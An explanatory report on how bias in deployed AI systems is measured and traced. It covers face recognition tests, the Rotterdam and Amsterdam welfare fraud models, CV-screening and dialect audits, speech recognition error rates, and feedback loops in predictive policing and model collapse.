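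This algorithm is clearly better than Cognitec's on these photographs, but the test cannot show that it has no bias in police work. Most of the photographs were sharp and well posed. The test found no false matches among 60 black women, but the software could still produce false matches for as many as 5% of black women. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may also close when the software searches millions of faces for a match to a poor picture, because the best-scoring stranger will score higher and the right person may score lower.

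The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) nevertheless calls the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". It does not name the supplier. Police forces will be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027, although the Home Office had earlier expected it to be in use in 2026.

The same announcement promises a law on police use of face recognition. Police could use only technology that had been independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

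In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan and expects it in the Police Reform Bill. The Commissioner asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. In 2024, police knew the results of an independent test but still chose a threshold that produced more bias. A duty to test would not have prevented this without some control over the threshold.

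Live face recognition compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested another company's live system, again with the 2022 photographs. Reusing them makes products easier to compare, but any gap in the collection affects every test.

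### When fairness measures disagree

Auditors often want a single number for a product's bias. The result can depend on whether they use the ratio of two groups' error rates or the difference between them, as in Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiments.

In the Cognitec results, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for black volunteers was about 140 times the rate for white volunteers, and the difference was about 5 percentage points. At 0.7, it was only 4.4 times as high, but the difference was 39 points. Lowering the threshold made the system much fairer as measured by the ratio but much less fair as measured by the difference, and it exposed far more people in every group to false matches.

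One of NIST's two summary measures divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For the six combinations of sex and ethnicity in the Cognitec test, it is about 4.5 at a threshold of 0.75 and 2.6 at 0.7, so the lower threshold scores better on this measure too. It is undefined at 0.8, because white men had no false matches and the geometric mean is therefore zero. NIST's other measure, the Gini coefficient, comes from the study of income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors become concentrated in a few groups.

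*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compared difference and ratio measures of bias with a new one based on sample size, and found that they can rank the same face recognition systems in different orders. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) observes that evaluators usually choose a few measures and assume, without saying so, that other measures would agree. In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) reports that the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

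Accounts of the international standard differ. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) says the standard calls for differences and ratios between groups but does not prescribe one overall score, while NIST describes its own two summary measures as mandatory under the same standard. The safest practice is to publish every group's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the operator uses. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer, and a police force can see how many people each setting would affect.

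The way a test groups people also limits which differences it can detect. The British test combined people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds into one category, so it could not detect the kind of differences between South and East Asian people that NIST looks for. Its published tables give no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

### Tracing errors back to training data

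None of these audits can establish how much of a disparity comes from the training data. Vendors seldom disclose which faces they trained on, and Idemia gave the National Physical Laboratory a finished program to run.

Comparing products does not show whether training data causes their bias, because the products differ in many ways at once. Idemia's algorithm may do better than Cognitec's because of more varied training data, a larger network or better handling of shadows. The cause of Microsoft's improvement between 2017 and 2018 is uncertain for the same reason. Kolla and Savadamuthu removed one group at a time from the training data. Their experiments make missing groups a plausible cause of bias, but do not show what happened inside a particular commercial product.

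Vendors could run such experiments on their own algorithms and publish the results. A buyer could require this in the contract, or at least ask how many people of each group were in the training data. Britain's planned bias tests would show police which groups a product fails, but not whether more varied training data would fix the problem, unless the rules also required disclosure from vendors.

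## Measuring bias in deployed welfare, hiring and speech systems

Auditors of face recognition can count errors because they know who is in the test photographs. They usually don't have the correct answers for welfare fraud or job applications, because much fraud goes undiscovered and employers never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

Auditors choose among three designs, depending on what they can access. If an operator shares the model and its data, auditors can examine both for faults. If they can only submit inputs, they can send pairs that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the outputs. Where a correct answer exists, they can check the output against it, as in speech recognition, where a person can transcribe the recording.

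### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and in an average year the city selected the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Investigators might ask them for bank statements or search their homes. The Pulitzer Center reported that a city alderman told a Dutch broadcaster the algorithm had "no bias in both the input and output".

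The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired published an audit of the model in 2023. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe nearly two years of requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, Rotterdam gave them the most access, releasing the model and its code. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead, but the web file that displayed the charts also contained the individual records. The records had no names or postcodes. They also had no labels, so the journalists could see whom the city had investigated but not what it had found.

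The model consists of 500 small decision trees. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each new tree is built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones, and the program combines all the values into a score. The model uses 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, roughly 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

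Braun and colleagues counted people as flagged if their scores were in the top tenth for the training file. They first compared the real people in the file. Parents, for example, made up almost 1.7 times as large a share of the flagged group as of the whole file. But parents differ from other people in many ways, so the journalists also made copies of the file that differed only in whether everyone had children, and scored each copy. A model passes this controlled test if, for every combination *c* of the other inputs,

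P(flagged | parent, c) = P(flagged | not a parent, c)

In the copy of the data where everyone had one child, the flagged share was only 1.09 times what it would have been under equal treatment. Most of the disparity for parents therefore came from related facts, such as having been in a relationship.

Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the simple test on real data, but almost 0.02 higher in the controlled test, where only sex changed. Some other characteristic, perhaps better Dutch, must have partly offset the effect of being a woman on the score. With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. It was 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several inputs at once, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men. Changing inputs this way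 can create unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a toddler, but the results were mostly similar on a synthetic dataset.

The training data may explain these test results. It included 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880, because that age group made up 6.9% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input by far, and younger people got higher scores.

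The city had also picked some people for the file at random and others because of anonymous tips, because they belonged to a group under special investigation, or because the risk model itself had selected them. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. If the city picks men at random and women on the basis of tips that prove right half the time, the file will show violations by 20% of the men and 50% of the women, and a model trained on it will wrongly rate women as more likely to cheat. About half the people in Rotterdam's file had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so the file over-represented rule-breakers, but nobody outside the city knows which groups this affected most.

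Without labels, the journalists could not calculate each group's error rates or retrain the model on a better sample, so the link to the training data is plausible but unproven. Some of the groups with high scores may also have broken the rules more often. That would be a weak defence of this model, because the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. If 21% of recipients had broken a rule, about 32% of the people the model selected would have done so, and the other 68% would have faced an investigation despite having broken no rule.

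Rotterdam accepted the findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It also confirmed that nobody had used the code's check for over-represented groups. The city had already paused the model in 2021, though some later accounts credit the journalists with stopping it. According to the Pulitzer Center, it paused the model after government-backed auditors warned that some inputs could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city told the journalists that it had changed the selection of inputs four times before giving up.

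### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam knew about these scandals when it designed Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted outside experts, used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out age, sex and nationality. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits.

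The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results. But it let the journalists calculate error rates for each group, which they could not do in Rotterdam. The table shows four measures for the original model.

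| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others merited investigation. When base rates differ, the measures cannot all agree, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

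In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few operators do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

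Data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants with faulty applications and non-Western applicants whose papers were in order, and less weight to the others. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of applicants in both groups. This is better evidence about cause than anything from Rotterdam, because if reweighting the data nearly removed the disparity, the disparity must have depended at least partly on the data.

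The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction had the side effect of widening this gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

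In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at choosing whom to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the excess investigations. The model had learned from data in which half the cases were suspicious, so its threshold was too low for a population in which few were. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may partly explain it, since the pilot was small. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men, the margin of error for that 4-point difference would also be about 4 points. The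 mix of applicants may also have changed since the earlier test. Nobody has traced the new disparity to the training data.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although city staff had wanted another year of testing. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

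The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. The entry was last edited in September 2025, but it still gives the result from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Changing one detail in the input

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers can run the same test on a language model at low cost and without the developer's permission. Like the controlled test in Rotterdam, it shows whether changing one detail changes the answer. It cannot show which answer is right, but there is rarely a good reason for the answers to differ when only the name has changed.

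In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They took about 2,000 tweets in African American English, paired each with a version in standard American English, and asked the models what the writer was like. The questions did not mention race. The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans' stereotypes about black people. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English 69% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62% of the time.

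When asked directly about black people, the newer of these models gave much more favourable answers. Training with human feedback had apparently reduced openly racist statements without removing the association with dialect. The models' responses to Appalachian and Indian English were less negative, so a general bias against non-standard English does not fully explain the results. The researchers had good reason to suspect the web text, but they could not show which part of it was responsible because they did not retrain any model on different text.

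The direction of bias in CV screening varies between studies. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank documents by how well they match a job description. The models favoured names common among white people in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five chat models by having them score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. These models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave black men lower scores than equally qualified white men. The researchers estimate that the differences would change an applicant's chance of getting hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

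In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report that several leading models seemed fair when given a simple prompt. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

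A preference for women and black applicants is hard to explain as a copy of past hiring decisions. It may come from later training meant to prevent discrimination, but outsiders cannot check this because developers do not publish the data for that stage. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so an employer who wants to know how a current model treats applicants would have to run the test again with the exact prompt its recruiters use.

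In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) came closer to linking a bias to its likely source. They examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger than men across occupations, especially well-paid ones, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. They found the same association between gender and age in nine language models trained on internet text.

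They then asked ChatGPT to write CVs for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. It made the women about a year and a half younger than the men on average, with less work experience. When it rated CVs, it gave the highest marks to older men. The researchers compared its answers for women with official statistics as well as with its answers for men, so they could show that its portrayal of women as younger was false. ChatGPT's bias matches the bias in the online material, which suggests a link, but the researchers did not have its training data.

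### Hiring tools that outsiders could not test

The best-known example of a biased hiring tool comes from a single news report. Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on information from five people familiar with the project. A team at Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the tool was not rating men and women equally for technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

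Engineers made the program neutral towards those terms, but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. It also favoured verbs more common on men's CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", and it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has published the model, the data, the exact label it learned to predict, or error rates for men and women. The shortage of women's CVs is only part of a plausible explanation, because a model marks down the word "women's" if the CVs containing it have worse labels, not merely because the word is rare. The labels could be worse because, for example, recruiters had rejected those applicants more often.

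Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations, faces a lawsuit over similar allegations. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, and that his CV listed Morehouse College, a historically black college, which could have revealed his race.

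The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools learn from data on each employer's existing staff and therefore prefer applicants who resemble those employees. Workday denies this, and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That addresses only part of the allegation, because other inputs can act as proxies for those characteristics.

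A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about 4 in 10,000 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. On a platform of this size, that would still be many people, and they are the most likely to sue. Many applicants also have a below-average chance for reasons unrelated to bias.

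The court has so far ruled on who may sue and on what grounds, but not on whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 it allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs at this stage need little more than plausible allegations. To win, they will have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. Two months later the judge extended the case to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring such claims.

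Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs will not see the test data. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the data. The plaintiffs therefore lack the kind of data that made the Amsterdam audit possible.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its response on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Employers can switch the features on or off, and Workday says employers make the decisions themselves. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data does not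 record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, because most applications end in rejection or silence whether or not the software is biased. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features, but that requires the applicants' missing ages. On 9 March 2027, the judge will hear arguments about whether the case can continue as a group action.

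### Comparing a transcript with what people said

Speech recognition is much easier to audit. A person transcribes a recording, the software transcribes it too, and the auditor counts the differences. The usual measure is the *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person said. If someone says "he be working late on Fridays" and the software writes "he working late on Friday", it has left out "be" and replaced "Fridays", so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

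In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) measured the word error rates of services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used about 20 hours of interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans, and matched the recordings by the speakers' age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five services did worse for black speakers. At least half the words were wrong, which makes a transcript close to useless, in 23% of the black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers' recordings.

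The black speakers came from North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and New York State, while the white speakers came from California, so region and recording conditions could account for part of the gap. But error rates were higher for people whose speech had more features of African American English, which suggests that dialect caused much of the gap.

The researchers also worked out which part of the software was probably failing. Speech recognisers of that period had one component that matched sounds to words and another that judged which sequences of words were likely. If the second had been at fault, the gap should have disappeared when black and white speakers used the same words. But on short phrases spoken by both groups, the error rate for black speakers was still about twice as high. The researchers concluded that the component for sounds was mainly responsible, probably because the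 companies had trained it on too few recordings of black speakers. This narrows down the cause more than most audits of commercial products do, but it is still an inference because the companies had not disclosed their recordings.

The 2020 error rates are for products that have since changed a great deal. Newer methods first train a model on large amounts of untranscribed speech, which could help with dialects that have few transcribed recordings. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested four models trained this way in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*. All four still made more errors on African American speech, especially on sentences with more features of the dialect.

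An average word error rate can also hide a rarer and more serious fault. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper contained whole phrases that nobody had said. More than a third of these invented phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent sentence. They were more common in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, apparently because these speakers pause for longer. An invented sentence hardly changes the word error rate of a long recording, but it could matter a great deal in a medical record.

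Google responded to the 2020 study by saying it had been working on speech variation for several years. In 2025 Google and Howard University, a historically black university in Washington, announced a collection of 600 hours of recorded African American English from speakers in 32 states. A company with access to the recordings could test whether training on them narrows the gap.

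## How bias grows when a system's outputs return as data

Some people were in Rotterdam's training file because the city's risk model had flagged them for investigation. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs influence the data that it or its successor later learns from. Such loops arise when officials use a model to decide where to look for wrongdoing, when developers collect text and pictures that earlier models produced, and when people adopt a model's errors and then label data for the next one.

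### Patrols that produce their own records

PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used to choose where to patrol, treats crimes like earthquakes, which make further shocks nearby more likely. It estimates the crime rate λ in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω × exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate. Each past incident, at time tᵢ, raises the estimate by an amount that depends on θ, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula uses only recorded incidents, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

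In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two areas, West Oakland and the streets around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use from health survey data. According to a summary from the American Mathematical Society, estimated use was similar across racial groups and slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%. The algorithm would still have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people.

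That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would lead to more recorded crimes. Under that assumption, the predictions moved further from the estimated rate of drug use and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have 6 past records from district A and 4 from district B. Their one patrol records one crime a day wherever it goes. The number of records from each district after 100 days depends on how the police choose where to send the patrol.

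| Where the patrol goes | Records, A against B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always to the district with more records | 106 against 4 | 96% |
| To each district in proportion to its records | 66 against 44 on average | 60% |
| To either district with equal chance | 56 against 54 on average | 51% |

Under the proportional rule, A's expected share of the records stays at 60%. The patrol has a 60% chance of going to A, which would give A 7 of 11 records, and a 40% chance of going to B, which would leave A with 6 of 11. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, or exactly 60%. The rule adds no bias, but it doesn't correct the original skew.

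Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this rule as an urn of coloured balls. Drawing a ball sends the patrol to the district of that colour, and finding a crime there adds another ball of the same colour. In each city, A's share of patrols fluctuates at first and then settles at a random value. If A starts with 6 balls and B with 4, that value follows a beta distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 points, and B has a one-in-four chance of ending up with most of the patrols. With 600 and 400 starting balls, A's final share would usually be within 3 points of 60%, so a long history of skewed records is harder to overcome than a short one.

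If crime rates differ even slightly in the urn model, every patrol eventually goes to one district. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. The second district should get about 52% of the patrols, but it eventually gets all of them. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with ten records, and we ignore chance, the second district will have only about 64% of the records after the police have collected 10,000.

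The drift is faster when old records expire. The researchers simulated this with figures from two Oakland areas. The first had 609 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day, and the second had 379 incidents and an estimated 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Patrols assigned in proportion to drug crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols came to spend all their time there.

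All the records in that simulation came from patrols. Real police also receive reports from residents, which don't depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that these reports reduce the problem but don't remove it. But their formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols, only 3 percentage points too many, if reports and patrol records have equal weight. This result assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere, which the researchers doubt.

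### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that police could apply without changing the software. Before updating the model, police would discard a larger share of the patrol records from districts they visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, they would drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B.

In the example with 6 and 4 records, 100 days of patrols produce about 60 records from A and 40 from B. Police keep 40% of the first and 60% of the second, which is 24 from each, so the original skew gradually becomes negligible. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be selected. When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm, its predictions were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio. Without the correction, they fluctuated wildly from one run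 to the next.

The correction, which discards some of the records at random, cannot help a district that patrols never visit. It also works only if officers find the same share of crimes in every district they patrol. If they make arrests in one district for things they overlook in another, the correction leaves that error in place.

### Evidence from real policing

PredPol objected that the Oakland study did not describe its product. It told Mic that it did not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This objection is strong, because the owner of a stolen car usually calls the police, so records of car theft depend much less on patrols. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which published summaries of the study, answered a different objection, that PredPol learns from crime reports and not from arrests. In its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum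 explains that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so officers probably began many of those reports.

The Markup (2021) examined predictions that PredPol had made for police forces and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is evidence of a skew, but it does not show that a feedback loop caused it, since the predictions could have been just as skewed on the first day. An earlier study of Los Angeles by PredPol's founders found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the areas to patrol. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have relied on the same skewed records.

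Neither study followed patrols and records through successive updates of the model, as observing a feedback loop would require. A police force could test for a loop by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen areas and checking whether the model's predictions drift away from what those patrols find.

### Models that learn from other models

A language model's output can return as training data when somebody publishes it and a crawler collects it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied an extreme case in which each model learns only from the previous model's output. They call the resulting decline *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the outputs all become alike.

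Chance alone can erase a group from the data. If a group makes up 1% of the data and each model passes on 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them is about the group, and then no later model can learn about it. If each model's outputs keep replacing the old data, one category eventually displaces all the others, and each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. With a million examples per round, however, chance would barely change a 1% share in ten rounds. In large datasets, a model's systematic tendency to favor common answers is the greater danger.

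Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process through nine generations. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It was 34 for the model trained on real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, performance fell only slightly.

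In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot studied what happens to minorities by training chains of image generators, along with classifiers that took their labels from the previous classifier. On a collection of celebrity faces, the smaller of the two gender groups vanished from the generated pictures within ten generations, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 15%. On FairFace, the pictures deteriorated badly, but the balance between groups survived. On a set of handwritten digits, the images drifted towards something like an 8. It is therefore hard to predict which group will lose out.

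Wyllie and colleagues also tried a repair that fills each training batch, as far as possible, with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and label. This preserved more of the smaller groups and generally made the classifiers fairer. It did not make the FairFace classifiers fairer, partly because the original generator produced too few adequate faces from most of the racial groups for resampling to draw on.

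Bias can also grow while a common measure of quality improves. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies, then repeatedly on its own continuations of them. They tested how well it recognised men's and women's occupations. Over five rounds, an index of the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while perplexity, the quality measure, improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

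That improvement means little, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model's own writing is easy to predict. The damage did show on a general knowledge test, where the score fell from 42% to 32%. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model had become worse at recognising occupations in general. A narrowing gap may therefore only mean that a model's errors are more evenly spread.

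### What real data can prevent

In all these experiments, at least some models learned only from output that replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because new web pages join old ones rather than replacing them. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, later models got steadily worse. When the new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here only means data from outside the loop.

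They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/n². Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds follow.

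Rare cases can disappear even when the average error is limited. In the same study, image generators that learned from accumulated pictures of faces still produced both men and women but apparently stopped showing them with glasses and accessories.

A worked example shows how much the source of the data matters. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the real data, and each model's output contains a tenth less of the group than its training data did. If p is the group's real share, r the fraction of each round's data that is new and real, and k the share that survives each round (here 0.9), then

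next share = r × p + (1 − r) × k × current share

With no real data, the share after ten rounds is 13% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 4.5%. With half real data, the share stops changing when it reaches 6.5% / (1 − 0.45), or about 11.8%. The table also includes two other cases.

| Training data in each round | Group's share after ten rounds | Group's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 4.5% | 0% |
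| 10% new real data, 90% output | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Half new real data, half output | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| All earlier data plus an equal-sized batch of output | 10.6% | falls ever more slowly towards 0% |

The last row differs from the two above it because keeping old data greatly slows the decline, but only collecting new real data stops it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also distinguishes these two strategies.

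*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing. *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for a lasting loss compared with training on real data alone, and holds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic fraction shrinks to nothing. The group in the example, which settles at 11.8%, has collapsed only in the second sense. Accumulation does not always prevent collapse even in the first sense: *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it works under standard assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly despite it.

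The web already mixes human and AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They corrected for the errors of AI detectors, which can be large. One detector they considered caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English.

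AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. It was also more common in English than in other languages, and on .com addresses than on government and university sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text, but will also miss many of the pages that small organisations and private individuals wrote.

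If 24% of every round's data were model output, the group's share in the worked example would fall slightly, from 13% to 12.6%, and settle there. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because a page counts as AI text even if a person wrote it and a model edited it, developers filter what they collect, and nobody knows the typical value of k. The synthetic share is also still rising.

### People who learn from a biased system

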